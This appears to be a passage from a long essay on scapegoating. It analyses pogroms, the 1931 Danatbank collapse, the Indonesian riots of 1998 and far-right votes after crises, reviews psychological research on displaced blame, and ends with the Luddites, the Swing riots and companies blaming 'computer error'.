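The risk of a pogrom also depended on what work local Jews did. The law barred most Jews in the Pale from farming, and many became traders instead. Jews made up 11% of the population but 92% of the grain traders and 37% of the moneylenders. When turmoil, a local crop failure and high grain prices coincided, the estimated chance of a pogrom was 12.5% where every moneylender and grain trader was Jewish, and about zero where no moneylenders and fewer than a fifth of grain traders were.

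Social scientists call such a group a middleman minority because it dominates trade or lending and so stands between producers and consumers. Other examples are the Chinese in Indonesia, the Lebanese in Sierra Leone, and the Greeks and Armenians of the Ottoman Empire. In the Pale, pogroms were no more common where Jews dominated trade in goods other than farm produce. This counts against an older explanation, that middlemen are attacked because farmers and workers regard trade and lending as parasitic, since that resentment should extend to traders in any goods.

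Grosfeld and colleagues argue that lenders and grain traders in effect insured their customers against bad harvests. In a bad year they often postponed a debt or forgave it, because they wanted to keep the customer. An invented example shows why turmoil could change this. After a bad harvest, a peasant could repay four roubles by selling his cow. If the lender insists on the money, he loses the customer. If he waits, he expects to earn two roubles a year for as long as they go on doing business. In calm times there is a 90% chance each year that they will, so the customer's future business is worth

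2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2 × 9 = 18 roubles

and the lender waits. When a war or the return of serfdom threatens to take the peasant away, the chance falls to 50%, and the same sum becomes

2 × (0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + …) = 2 × 1 = 2 roubles

The lender now does better by demanding the four roubles. The peasant, who was counting on more time, has to sell the cow just when losing it hurts him most. According to Jedwab and colleagues, towns in 1348 had a reason to spare Jews whose work complemented that of other residents. But in the Pale, providing a useful service put Jews in danger once they could no longer afford to be lenient.

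### Were the pogroms scapegoating?

Grosfeld and colleagues call their evidence "inconsistent with the scapegoating hypothesis", by which they mean that the majority blames Jews for all its misfortunes. They argue that if this were right, the famine of 1891 should have led to pogroms, and the local Jews' occupations should not have mattered.

The first wave of pogroms does not fit the explanation that people always blamed the Jews but attacked them only when the state was too weak to stop it. In 1881 the authorities arrested 3,675 people for taking part in pogroms, tried 2,359 and exiled more than 1,000 to Siberia. After studying the police records, most historians gave up the early view that the government had organised the pogroms to deflect discontent from itself. However, the police failed to stop some of the worst pogroms of the second wave, when monarchist gangs known as the Black Hundreds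 blamed the Jews for the revolution.

The researchers' argument counts against a simple form of scapegoating, in which any misfortune can prompt an attack, but it does not rule out scapegoating in the ordinary sense. A peasant whose lender called in a debt had a real grievance against that lender, but the mobs attacked Jews as a group. At Balta in March 1882 they looted about 1,200 houses and shops, which can hardly all have belonged to lenders and grain traders. Agitators had also spread a rumour that Jews had murdered the tsar.

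The account fits the first two waves better than the third. After the state collapsed in 1917, pogroms that followed a crop failure depended much more on how many Jews lived in a place, whatever their work. The evidence that lenders called in their debts is indirect, since it comes mainly from where and when the pogroms took place. The figures on occupations come from a single census in 1897. Although the study covers 128 years, its conclusions about timing depend on only three waves, which had many other things in common.

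### The bank that failed in 1931

In the German banking crisis of 1931, two large banks failed at once, but the public blamed one far more than the other.

Jakob Goldschmidt, who was Jewish, headed Danatbank, the second-largest bank in Germany. The bank had lent the textile company Nordwolle a sum equal to 80% of its own capital. Nordwolle went bankrupt in June 1931, after its managers had speculated badly and hidden the losses in a Dutch shell company. Danatbank failed in July. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, Dresdner Bank also failed, and the government closed all the banks for three weeks.

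Nazi newspapers called Goldschmidt a "bank Jew" and claimed he had profited from the collapse. Joseph Goebbels, the party's propaganda chief, told his staff to use the crisis against the Weimar Republic. As head of Danatbank, Goldschmidt was responsible for lending so much to one company. But the crisis also had causes outside his control, including the failure of a large Austrian bank in May, withdrawals by foreign investors and a dispute with France over war reparations. *Financial crises and political radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that Danatbank had lent more carelessly than the other big banks.

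Of the 209 German cities in one study, just under half had a Danatbank branch or strong business ties to the bank. Incomes fell by 14% on average, and by about 8 percentage points more in those cities than elsewhere. Between the elections of September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi Party's share of the national vote rose from 18.3% to 37.4%. Its share rose by an extra 2.9 points in the cities with ties to Danatbank. Before the bank failed, the party had done no better in these cities than in others.

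Where antisemitism had a long history, the effect was about three times as large:

| Cities | Extra rise in the Nazi vote where Danatbank was present |
|---|---|
| No votes for antisemitic parties before 1914 | 1.9 points |
| Some votes for antisemitic parties before 1914 | 6.0 points |
| No earlier pogrom | 1.8 points |
| An earlier pogrom | 6.1 points |

Only about 50 cities had either kind of history, so the larger figures are less precise than they look. The party's vote did not generally rise faster in antisemitic cities that had no connection with the bank, so prejudice seems to have added to the swing mainly in cities that were also connected to the failed bank.

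The best evidence that blame mattered as well as poverty comes from comparing Danatbank with Dresdner Bank. Their failures reduced local incomes by about the same amount, but *From Finance to Fascism* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that the Nazi vote surged only in places exposed to Danatbank. Dresdner Bank also had many Jews in senior positions, so the presence of Jewish managers can't by itself explain the difference. Newspapers mentioned Danatbank's head, Goldschmidt, about 50 times as often during the crisis as before it, while mentions of Dresdner Bank's directors hardly changed. (Most of the newspapers counted were Austrian, because few German ones from the period have been digitized.)

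The effect accounts for only a small part of Hitler's rise. An extra 2.9 points in just under half the cities averages about 1.3 points across all of them, while the party's vote there rose by 17 points. But people who had never used Danatbank also read about it in the papers, so a comparison between cities may understate the effect.

The hostility continued after 1933, when cities with ties to Danatbank saw more attacks on synagogues, more letters to *Der Stürmer* and more deportations of Jews than other cities, relative to their size or Jewish population.

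### Indonesia in 1998

Indonesia's currency collapsed during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–1998. Ethnic Chinese made up about 3% of the population but dominated business, and the government largely kept them out of politics and the army. When food prices quadrupled, riots broke out in five towns on Java, and most of the rioters attacked Chinese shops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indonesia's Chinese Fearful of Backlash*.

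When a falling currency pushes up the price of rice, customers hear about it from the shopkeeper. Human Rights Watch's *Economic Crisis Leads to Scapegoating of Ethnic Chinese* (1998) judged that the early riots in Indonesia were largely spontaneous, but that senior officials and officers had made things worse by hinting about "rats" and "traitors" and by failing to explain that shopkeepers were not to blame for the shortages. At the same time, the government was harassing two prominent Chinese Indonesian businessmen, Jusuf and Sofyan Wanandi. APSN (1998), an Asia-Pacific solidarity network, argued that powerful people in the government were glad to divert attention from their own part in the crisis. It said they only had to hold back the police for a while, without needing to stir up hatred.

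In February 1998, rioters burned and looted more than 150 Chinese-owned shops in the Javanese town of Pamanukan. Three days later, a newspaper reporter found soldiers napping in the shade and no Chinese people on the streets (Harsono, 1998, *Indonesia*).

In April, Sidel (1998), in a briefing also titled *Indonesia*, wrote that the riots had given rise to "somewhat exaggerated fears" of wider disorder. In May, much worse riots broke out in Jakarta and other cities, and President Suharto resigned after three decades in power. Tens of thousands of ethnic Chinese left the country. Human Rights Watch said that part of the army might have organised the violence or deliberately let it get out of hand, and quoted an observer who called it "racialized state terrorism". If that is right, the May riots were deflection on a large scale, although many rioters may have sincerely blamed the shopkeepers.

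In Indonesia, as in the Pale, an economic shock came during political turmoil and the victims were middlemen. But the causes may have differed. Grosfeld and colleagues think that lenders in the Pale withdrew a service their customers relied on. In Indonesia, high prices and official hints seem enough to explain why rioters chose Chinese shops, whether or not the owners had stopped giving credit.

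### Far-right votes after financial crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) examined 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a banking crisis, far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30% on average, equivalent to a rise from 6% to about 7.8%. Far-left parties gained less.

Neither ordinary recessions nor severe slumps without a financial crash had a similar effect. This is evidence against the view that hardship alone makes people turn on outsiders. People may react differently to a banking crisis because they can see that, unlike a drought, it resulted from someone's decisions. This is only a guess, since election results do not show whom voters blamed.

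The effect did not usually last. Cohen-Setton, an economist who summarised the research, notes that ten years after a crisis, the far-right vote no longer differed significantly from its historical average.

The researchers also had to decide which parties counted as extreme. They could not do so reliably for elections before 1919, and some of their choices for later elections are debatable, such as placing Italy's Five Star Movement on the far left. People also vote for far-right parties for reasons other than blame. Doerr and colleagues cite research on Hungary, where a currency crisis won votes for a far-right party that had promised to help people with their mortgages. They list other explanations for the rise of such parties, including immigration, spending cuts, foreign competition and new technology.

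### Immigrants and bankers after 2008

The crash of 2008 began with bad mortgages in the United States. Immigrants did not cause it, but hostility towards them grew. In Greece, the government had borrowed more than it could repay, for reasons unrelated to migrants. The neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn rose from 0.3% of the Greek vote in 2009 to about 7% in 2012, while its members attacked migrants in the streets. Some American commentators blamed the crash on a 1977 law that encouraged banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods, many of them Black or Hispanic. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that only 6% of high-cost mortgages had any connection with that law.

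The case against bankers was much stronger. The commission concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. Lenders had made loans that they knew many borrowers could not afford, and banks had packaged these loans and sold them to investors. By 2007 some of the largest investment banks held $40 of assets for every $1 of their own capital, so a 2.5% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped out that capital. Particular people had made these decisions, and investigators could check them against accounts and emails.

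Bankers were only one cause of the crash. The commission also blamed credit-rating agencies, households that had borrowed too much, and regulators, who had the power to stop the worst lending but did not use it. Four of its ten members refused to sign the conclusions. Three of them pointed to abundant cheap credit, which had also caused housing bubbles in other countries, and the fourth blamed the government's housing policy. Even on these accounts, the banks had taken risks they could not survive.

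Most of the blame placed on the heads of the big banks was therefore accountability, and their punishment was, if anything, light. JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $13 billion in 2013 and Bank of America nearly $17 billion in 2014, but shareholders bore the cost. Almost no senior American banker went to prison.

Anger at banks could still harm people who were not to blame for the crisis. On 5 May 2010, during a protest in Athens against spending cuts, someone threw petrol bombs into a branch of Marfin Bank. Three employees died in the fire.

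## How psychologists explained and tested scapegoating, 1939 to the 2020s

The three employees who died in Marfin Bank had not run up Greece's debts, but people furious about those debts could reach a bank branch more easily than a minister or the head of a bank. Psychologists have tried since the 1930s to explain why people take out their anger on others who are not to blame, and economists have more recently run experiments on the question.

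In *Frustration and Aggression* (1939), John Dollard and four colleagues at Yale University argued that people become aggressive when something stops them from getting what they want. If they cannot attack the cause, or would suffer for doing so, they attack somebody else. On this theory, attacks should become more common when more people are frustrated, and the victims should be people who cannot hit back. The attacker does not have to believe that the victim did anything wrong.

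The theory borrowed from psychoanalysis the idea that aggression builds up until a person lets it out. Simply Psychology's *Scapegoat Theory In Psychology* explains that this was wrong, since people who act aggressively tend to become more aggressive afterwards. Frustration also often produces anger without an attack, and the theory does not explain which of several defenceless groups a crowd will choose.

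### Cotton prices and lynchings

Robert Sears, one of Dollard's co-authors, soon tested the theory on lynchings with Carl Hovland, another Yale psychologist. In a lynching, a mob kills someone for an alleged crime without a trial. The Tuskegee Institute recorded 4,743 cases in the United States between 1882 and 1968. About 90% took place in the South, and 72% of the victims were Black, according to *Saving lives one bale at a time* (Lombardi and Mriziq, 2022).

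Hovland and Sears (1940), in *Minor Studies of Aggression*, compared the number of lynchings each year from 1882 to 1930 with the value of cotton, the South's main crop, and with the Ayres index, an early measure of national business conditions. Mobs lynched between 7 and 155 Black people a year in this period, according to the University of Toronto's *Hovland and Sears Lynching data*. Hovland and Sears reported a strong negative correlation, with more lynchings when the economy was doing badly.

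Hovland and Sears explained the violence as displacement. Farmers could not attack a low price, and the merchants and landlords they might associate with it were protected by the law and their own wealth. So farmers directed their anger at people whom the two psychologists described as "unable to mobilize adequate retribution".

The result quickly became famous. *An American Dilemma* (Myrdal, 1944), an influential study of race in the United States, treated the correlation as established. But Mintz objected in 1946 that the correlation shrank a great deal once he removed the long-term trend in lynchings. Lynchings became much rarer between the 1890s and the 1920s, so anything else that rose or fell over those decades will seem related to them. Social scientists mostly went on citing the original result, and in 1987 three critics called it "a thesis too good to be false".

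In 1988 Hepworth and West repeated the test with modern methods. They first removed the trend from each series, along with anything predictable from earlier years, so that only unexpected changes remained. This suits the theory, because people feel frustrated when things turn out worse than they expected. Hepworth and West found no clear link between lynchings and cotton, but a sizeable one between lynchings and the Ayres index.

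In *From Lynching to Gay Bashing*, Green, Glaser and Rich (1998) then made small changes to the test to see whether the link would hold. The table gives their correlations after the same kind of adjustment. A correlation can range from −1 to +1, and a negative figure means that more Black people were lynched when the economy was worse than expected.

| Years | Measure of lynchings | Ayres index | Value of cotton per acre | Growth in national output per person |
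|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1882–1920 | Logarithm | −0.22 | +0.09 | −0.04 |
| 1882–1920 | Plain number | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 1882–1930 | Logarithm | −0.42 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| 1882–1930 | Plain number | −0.20 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| 1882–1938 | Logarithm | −0.13 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| 1882–1938 | Plain number | −0.17 | −0.13 | −0.03 |

Only one correlation is large, and it comes from the combination that Hepworth and West used. Their logarithms turn absolute differences into proportional ones. Mobs lynched 102 Black people in 1898, 51 in 1922 and 17 in 1925. The logarithms of these numbers are 2.01, 1.71 and 1.23, so the fall of 34 from 1922 to 1925 counts for more than the fall of 51 from 1898 to 1922. Much of the correlation therefore comes from the 1920s, when there were relatively few lynchings.

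Lynchings fell as the economy shrank from 1930 to 1932, though the Great Depression should have given the theory its strongest support. Between 1930 and 1931, output per person fell by 8.5%, and lynchings fell from 20 to 12. The next year output fell by another 15.4%, and lynchings fell to 6.

The sociologists Beck and Tolnay defended a narrower version in 1990. They found that lynchings rose when cotton prices fell, but only between 1882 and 1900. They suggested that the link later disappeared because farming became less important, segregation laws tightened and many Black and white people left the South. Green and colleagues replied that this result, too, changed with small alterations to the method. *Lynchings, labour, and cotton in the US south* (Christian, 2017) confirmed much of Beck and Tolnay's account with new data.

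Cotton prices for the whole South may be the wrong measure, because when the harvest is poor in most places, the price rises and a county with a good crop does very well. Lombardi and Mriziq therefore used local harvests in 67 areas of the cotton-growing South in the early twentieth century. They treated heavy rain in May, which damages cotton, as a natural shock to the harvest. In an area with about two inches more May rain than usual, the cotton yield fell by about 10%, and the chance of at least one lynching in the year from August rose by roughly 9 to 13 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 28%.

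This is the best evidence so far for a link, but it comes from only 199 observations. When the two economists compared harvests with lynchings directly, without using the rain, they found no connection. They think other influences on the harvest hid the link. A wet spring may also have affected violence in some way other than through the cotton crop.

Later research has not supported the national correlation that made the study famous. A local link between ruined crops and lynchings is still plausible, but frustration is only one possible explanation. Arthur Raper, who noticed the pattern before Hovland and Sears, thought that white and Black farm labourers were competing for work. White workers who attacked Black people to drive them out of jobs would have been pursuing their own interests rather than venting anger about ruined crops. Public officials who defended lynching also usually accused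 Black people of immorality rather than of causing hard times.

### How long anger lasts

Green and colleagues also tested the theory on more recent crimes. They counted the attacks on Black, white, Jewish, Asian, and gay and lesbian people that New York City police recorded as hate crimes each month from 1987 to 1995. Unemployment in the city rose from 4.3% in 1988 to 13% in 1992, so frustration should have varied a good deal. They compared attacks on each group with unemployment in the same month and in each of the twelve months before. Four of these 65 correlations were statistically significant, when about three would be expected by chance, and two of the four linked higher unemployment to fewer attacks.

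*Hate Groups and Hate Crime* similarly describes the evidence as mixed and cites research that found no relationship between economic conditions and attacks on foreigners in Germany in the early 1990s.

One explanation is that anger fades before a mob can gather. In an early experiment, rats given an electric shock were more aggressive towards a target that appeared two seconds later, but not towards one that appeared after six. People stay angry for longer, but in one study their urge to retaliate for an insult had largely gone after an hour. Child abuse does rise in recessions, perhaps because the victim is already in the house.

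Green and colleagues suggest that hard times lead to organised violence mainly when politicians, unions or movements sustain people's anger and tell them whom to blame. For example, propaganda about Black workers taking jobs preceded the 1917 race riots in East St. Louis. The Nazi press similarly blamed Jakob Goldschmidt during the banking crisis of 1931. This amendment is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, since frustration then matters mainly when someone exploits it.

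### Allport on guilt and Girard on rivalry

Gordon Allport, a psychologist at Harvard, gave more weight to guilt. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) and an earlier pamphlet, he argued that people who feel guilty or inferior see their own faults in others and punish others for them. The faults did not have to match, so a man ashamed of his sexual desires might accuse a minority of greed. If Allport was right, people with more to feel guilty about should be more hostile to outgroups.

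The main weakness of this idea was that almost every prejudice could count as evidence for it, because it allowed any private shame to turn into any accusation. Researchers who tested it found little support for it, and psychologists lost interest as psychoanalysis went out of fashion.

René Girard, a French literary scholar who worked in the United States, began with rivalry instead. In *Violence and the Sacred* (1972) and *The Scapegoat* (1982), he argued that people learn what to want by copying one another, so they end up wanting the same things and fighting over them. Each act of revenge leads to another. Eventually people also copy one another's choice of enemy, until the whole community turns on one victim. Once the victim is dead or gone, the quarrels stop because everyone has just united against the same person. People take this peace as proof that the victim had caused the trouble.

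If Girard is right, scapegoating should follow conflict within a community and end it, at least for a time. He thought the victim could be almost anyone who stands out and has nobody to avenge them, including kings, who stand out as much as beggars do.

Girard's evidence came mostly from myths, plays and texts by persecutors, including a French poem that blames Jews for the Black Death. Where a myth contained no murder, he often argued that later storytellers had hidden one, which makes his theory very hard to refute. The witch trials fit the theory badly, since a burning often led to more accusations rather than peace. Communities can also make peace without a victim, as the Romans did when they dropped their lawsuits during the epidemic of 399 BC.

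### A culprit who could have done it

In the early 2000s Peter Glick proposed that scapegoating depends on ideology. He argued that when a whole society suffers and nobody understands why, people are drawn to a movement that blames a group and promises to deal with it. Because the group must seem capable of causing the damage, Glick expected successful minorities to be in more danger than helpless ones. The Nazis, for example, pointed to Jewish success in banking, industry and the press as evidence of a worldwide conspiracy. In a Polish survey from 2010, people who felt deprived were more antisemitic, partly because they were more likely to believe that Jews controlled things.

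Glick's theory is hard to test because accusers can invent a victim's power. Even a poor widow could seem capable of ruining a harvest if her neighbours thought she was a witch. If a belief in secret powers counts, any victim can look powerful after the fact. The theory is easier to test where researchers measure what people think of a group before the disaster.

Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild found in 2010 that reminding people of unrelated dangers can make an enemy seem more powerful. They reminded some participants of hazards that could strike anyone, such as natural disasters and airborne diseases. These participants then held a personal enemy more responsible for possible misfortunes unrelated to the hazards, such as lost computer files or suspicious activity in a bank account. In a follow-up, participants who had thought about such hazards felt more in control of their lives if they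 also read about an enemy who could do them many kinds of harm.

### Oil companies and the Amish

Rothschild and colleagues combined the two motives, guilt and the need for control, in their dual-motive model of 2012. They argued that people who scapegoat out of guilt will do so less if they can feel like good people again, and that people who scapegoat because they feel helpless will do so less if they can feel in control of something.

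In their first experiment, 114 people on a university campus filled in questionnaires in return for candy. A third of the questionnaires were meant to make people feel guilty and asked about habits that harm the environment, such as driving short distances. Another third were meant to make people feel powerless. They said that the damage had unknown causes and asked about things such as tornadoes. The rest asked about ordinary student life. Everyone then rated how much oil companies deserved blame and punishment for environmental damage, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 3.9 after the neutral questions, 4.5 after the questions about habits and 4.7 after those about unknown causes. Both increases were fairly large, at about 0.6 and 0.75 standard deviations.

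The second experiment tested the remedies. Sixty-one students read one of three versions of an invented article, which attributed climate change to young Americans like themselves, to middle-aged Americans or to unknown causes. They then wrote a few sentences about either something that made them feel like a good person or something they had complete control over. Finally, they rated how much blame international corporations deserved for climate change.

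| The article blamed | Blame after writing about being a good person | Blame after writing about something they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Young Americans | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Unknown causes | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Middle-aged Americans | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The results closely matched the prediction. Students who had read that their own age group was at fault blamed corporations less after remembering that they were decent people, but not after writing about control. Among students who had read that nobody knew the cause, only writing about control reduced blame. However, each of the six groups had only about ten students, so the pattern needs confirmation from a larger study.

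In the third experiment, 64 students read that either their own age group or unknown causes were to blame. They then answered questions about either oil companies or the Amish, a Christian community that avoids much modern technology. Among students who had read that their own group was at fault, those asked about oil companies felt less guilty than those asked about the Amish (3.2 against 4.3 out of 6) and were less willing to act on global warming (2.7 against 3.6). Among students who had read that the cause was unknown, those asked about oil companies felt more in control of their lives (4.8 against 4.1). Unexpectedly, they also felt guiltier, perhaps because the oil companies reminded them of their own driving.

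A more basic problem is that oil companies have contributed to climate change. The experiments show that guilt and uncertainty changed how much people blamed the companies, but not that people blamed them more than they deserved. Students who rated their blame at 4.7 out of 6 may have been closer to the truth than those who rated it at 3.9. Even so, the results are a warning that someone can blame the right company partly to feel better about their own behaviour.

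Rothschild and Keefer studied the guilt motive further in *A Cleansing Fire* (2017). They argue that people's outrage on behalf of victims can relieve guilt about their own part in harming them. Bowdoin College's *Rothschild: Moral Outrage Can Be Self-Serving* (2017) gives their example of Americans who were outraged at conditions in the Chinese factories that made iPhones but kept buying the phones. Rothschild told the college that guilty people may look for "a bigger, badder bogeyman". The factory workers' complaints were still real, even if guilt motivated the outrage.

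### Punishing a bystander in Slovakia

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to know whether attackers believe the victim is guilty or stand to gain from the attack. For *Shifting Punishment on Minorities* (2023), Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues designed a game that ruled out both. They ran it in 2017 in eastern Slovakia, where Roma make up about 15% of the population and face widespread prejudice.

The main participants were 337 students from the Slovak majority, aged 18 to 23. Each student made decisions about three strangers, Persons A, B and C, who had each earned 8 euros for some work. Person A could destroy some or all of B's earnings but gained nothing by doing so. Person C had no part in this. The student then decided how much of C's money to destroy, at a cost of 10 cents for every euro. For each stranger, the student saw a sheet of twenty photographs and knew only that the stranger was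 one of the people on it. B always came from the Slovak majority. The researchers chose at random whether A and C were from the majority or Roma.

When A had done nothing, the students took almost nothing from C, the bystander, whether C was Roma or not. But for every euro that A destroyed, they took about 8 cents more from a majority bystander and 16 cents more from a Roma bystander, or roughly 0.64 and 1.28 euros if A destroyed all 8 euros. The students were just as harsh towards Roma bystanders when A came from the majority, so they were not simply punishing one Roma for what another had done.

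Only 23% of the students punished the bystander. In a separate task, the researchers let them punish A, the person who had done the harm, and the students responded about five times as strongly to the damage.

The students knew that C was innocent, so their choices cannot have been misattribution. The choices look like displacement, but Bauer and colleagues accept that other motives could explain them. Seeing someone behave badly may have made the students feel freer to act on prejudice, or they may have disliked seeing a Roma worker end up with more money than a majority worker who had done the same job.

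The researchers conclude that prejudice can stay hidden until someone suffers an injustice. The 2020 Czech experiment, which some of them also ran, casts some doubt on this, because participants gave Roma less even though nobody had done anything wrong. But taking money away cost participants nothing in that experiment, which may have made mild prejudice easier to detect.

The team also had 484 young Roma play the game. They took money from bystanders too, but showed no sign of treating majority bystanders worse than Roma ones. This fits the view that people pass punishment down to a weaker group. But the difference between Roma and majority participants was only borderline significant, and many Roma participants had more trouble understanding the rules. The experimenters were all from the majority, which may have made Roma participants more careful.

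### A crisis as an excuse

Economists have proposed that a crisis can increase open hostility without making anyone more prejudiced. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues note in *Scapegoating During Crises* (2022) that many people hide their prejudice because others would think badly of them. Someone who campaigns against immigrants looks like a bigot when jobs are plentiful, but may look like a worried worker when factories are closing.

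An invented example shows how this could work. In good times, ten people in a town join an anti-immigrant group, eight because they are prejudiced and two because they fear for their jobs. Anyone who sees a neighbour join can assume an 80% chance that the neighbour is prejudiced. Then a factory closes, and ten more people join because they fear for their jobs. Now only eight of the twenty members, or 40%, are prejudiced. Joining therefore looks less shameful, and four prejudiced people who had been keeping quiet also join. Membership has grown from 10 to 24, although nobody has become more prejudiced.

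To test part of this idea, the researchers told 1,952 Americans about Mike, a factory worker who lost his job in the financial crisis of 2008 and joined an anti-immigration organisation. Half of them read that he joined shortly before the crisis, and half that he joined shortly after. The participants then explained in their own words why they thought he had joined. In the first group, 9.9% used words such as "racist" or "bigot", compared with 4.9% in the second. Most of this difference came from people who had voted for Joe Biden, of whom 16.4% used such words in the first group and about 8% in the second. Few Trump voters used them in either group. Jobs or work were mentioned by 73.8% of the first group and 80.2% of the second.

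The experiment shows that people judge hostility more leniently when a crisis can explain it. It did not test whether prejudiced people notice this leniency and become more outspoken. Fear of what others think cannot explain the Slovak results, because those students chose in private, although they may have wanted to justify their choices to themselves.

### Weak targets and powerful ones

The theories disagree mainly about whether scapegoats are weak or powerful. Dollard, Hovland and Sears expected people to attack those who could not hit back, and Allport also thought that vulnerable groups were in most danger. Bouguettaya, Walsh and Team (2022), in *Social and Cognitive Psychology Theories in Understanding COVID-19*, similarly suggest that a high-status group may blame a lower-status one to protect its own standing. In Yu's 2025 model, a leader looks for someone whose position makes them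 vulnerable. Glick and Rothschild instead expected people to blame someone who seemed strong enough to have caused the disaster.

Rothschild and colleagues say that their third experiment contradicts the older view, because blaming the Amish did not reduce the students' guilt or increase their sense of control. But the Amish, who are known for driving horse-drawn buggies, are an implausible cause of climate change whether they are weak or strong. The students also risked no retaliation from an oil company by filling in a questionnaire, so the experiment left out the reason Hovland and Sears gave for attacks on the weak.

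The Slovak game has the opposite limitation. The students knew exactly who had caused the harm, so they did not need to find a culprit capable of causing it, and the game could not show whether people looking for an explanation prefer a powerful target.

"Powerful" also has two meanings in this dispute: able to cause the disaster, or able to take revenge on an attacker. Many historical victims were thought by their accusers to have the first kind of power but had little of the second. In 1348 people believed that Jews could poison wells across Europe, but the Jews of Strasbourg could not defend themselves. Much the same was true of Chinese Indonesians in 1998. People who want an explanation and people who want someone to attack can both easily target such a group, so these cases are almost useless for deciding between the theories.

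Cases where the same people hold both kinds of power are more informative. The cholera riots count against the idea that people attack only those who cannot retaliate, because even the local officials whom the crowds usually attacked could call in troops.

Voters can punish the powerful safely because the ballot is secret. Hovland and Sears cited a study of rainfall and American presidential elections over sixty years, which found that the party in power stayed in office after seven of the eight wetter-than-normal terms and lost after six of the seven drier ones. Presidents don't control the rain, so some of these defeats may have been undeserved, but voters could also have been judging how the government dealt with a drought. Green and colleagues point out that later research in many countries has confirmed that governments lose votes when the economy is bad, while the link between the economy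 and lynching, which Hovland and Sears reported in the same article, has largely not been supported.

The theories also disagree about whether a better explanation of the disaster would reduce scapegoating. If people scapegoat because they need to understand what happened, learning the real cause should make them stop. If they scapegoat out of frustration, learning it should make little difference, and if the real cause is their own behaviour, guilt could make them scapegoat more. The cholera riots in Russia and Italy continued long after scientists had found the bacterium, but many of the rioters did not believe the scientists, so the riots are only weak evidence against the theory that people scapegoat because they need an explanation.

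## Machines and foreigners: who was blamed for lost work, from the Luddites to 2023

New machinery has repeatedly put people out of work since the eighteenth century. In England in the 1810s and 1830s, some of these workers attacked the machines. Two centuries later, workers in rich countries often blamed immigrants and foreign competition instead, even where machines were the larger cause.

### What the Luddites broke

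The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machinery between 1811 and 1816. They took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, smashed two knitting frames in 1779. They usually attacked at night in small bands. Early in 1812, masked men with pistols, hammers and clubs broke into the house of George Ball, a framework-knitter near Nottingham, hit him and destroyed five stocking frames.

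The Luddites' grievances varied by region. Nottinghamshire knitters objected to how some of the merchants who employed them used the stocking frame, a machine more than two hundred years old. These merchants were cutting pay, hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and selling cheap stockings sewn together from cut cloth. In Yorkshire the leaders were croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth. They wanted to get rid of new shearing frames that did the same job with far fewer workers.

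Historians disagree about whether the Luddites hated the machines or attacked them to put pressure on employers. In 1952 Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal and workers could not safely strike, but they could threaten an employer's property. Hobsbawm's account fits Nottinghamshire, where Luddites often spared the frames of merchants who paid the customary rates. It fits the croppers less well, because no agreement on pay would have saved their trade.

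The Luddites had a real grievance against the owners of the machines, but war with France and poor harvests had also made them poorer. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital offence. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* puts the number of active Luddites in the low thousands, in an industry that employed as many as a million people. It argues that they got little support because most people gained from cheaper cloth.

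### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The evidence is better for the Swing riots, which began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties. Farm labourers and village craftsmen set fires and attacked officials, and by the end of the year they had attacked 514 threshing machines. Labourers had always threshed by hand, separating the grain from its husks, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

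Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They located machines using agricultural surveys and newspaper advertisements, such as notices of farms for sale. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 13.6% of those with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or parishes with machines may have been prone to unrest for other reasons. The two economists therefore used soil type as an instrument for the number of machines. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and fewer riots. Before 1830, soil type had made no difference to unrest.

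By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure is hard to take literally, because threshing machines had been advertised in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked one. If the records caught about one machine in nine, the estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per machine (6.5 ÷ 9). The 1830 harvest was also poor, and if wheat-growing parishes suffered most from it, the soil could have affected unrest through the harvest as well as through the machines.

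Unemployment figures support the link between machines and riots. In winter 1834, unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, while in summer, when there was little threshing to do, the machines made no difference. The link was weaker in the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, and stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to graze a cow or a few sheep.

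The threshing machine was therefore a correct target rather than a scapegoat. The labourers were right about what it did, unlike the people who burned phone masts in 2020, and breaking it put the loss on the farmer who had chosen to use it. Setting fires went further than breaking machines. The courts' response was more extreme still. They passed 252 death sentences, although the government commuted most of them.

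### "Computer error"

In the 1960s, companies blamed machines for billing mistakes. Banks, shops and utilities had moved their accounts onto computers, and they often told customers who complained about a wrong bill that it was a "computer error". In many cases someone had typed in a wrong figure or written a faulty program. This was an odd kind of deflection, because nobody can punish a computer, and it harmed customers by leaving them with no person to hold responsible.

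Companies went on blaming "computer error", but courts soon stopped accepting the excuse. A car buyer in Kentucky showed agents of Ford's credit company cancelled cheques proving his payments were up to date, and they took the car anyway. The company blamed a computer. In 1969 the state's highest court answered that "trust in the infallibility of a computer is hardly a defense". Three years later a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake, reasoning that a computer only follows the instructions people give it. In 1974 Congress gave credit-card companies at most 90 days to correct a disputed bill or explain it.

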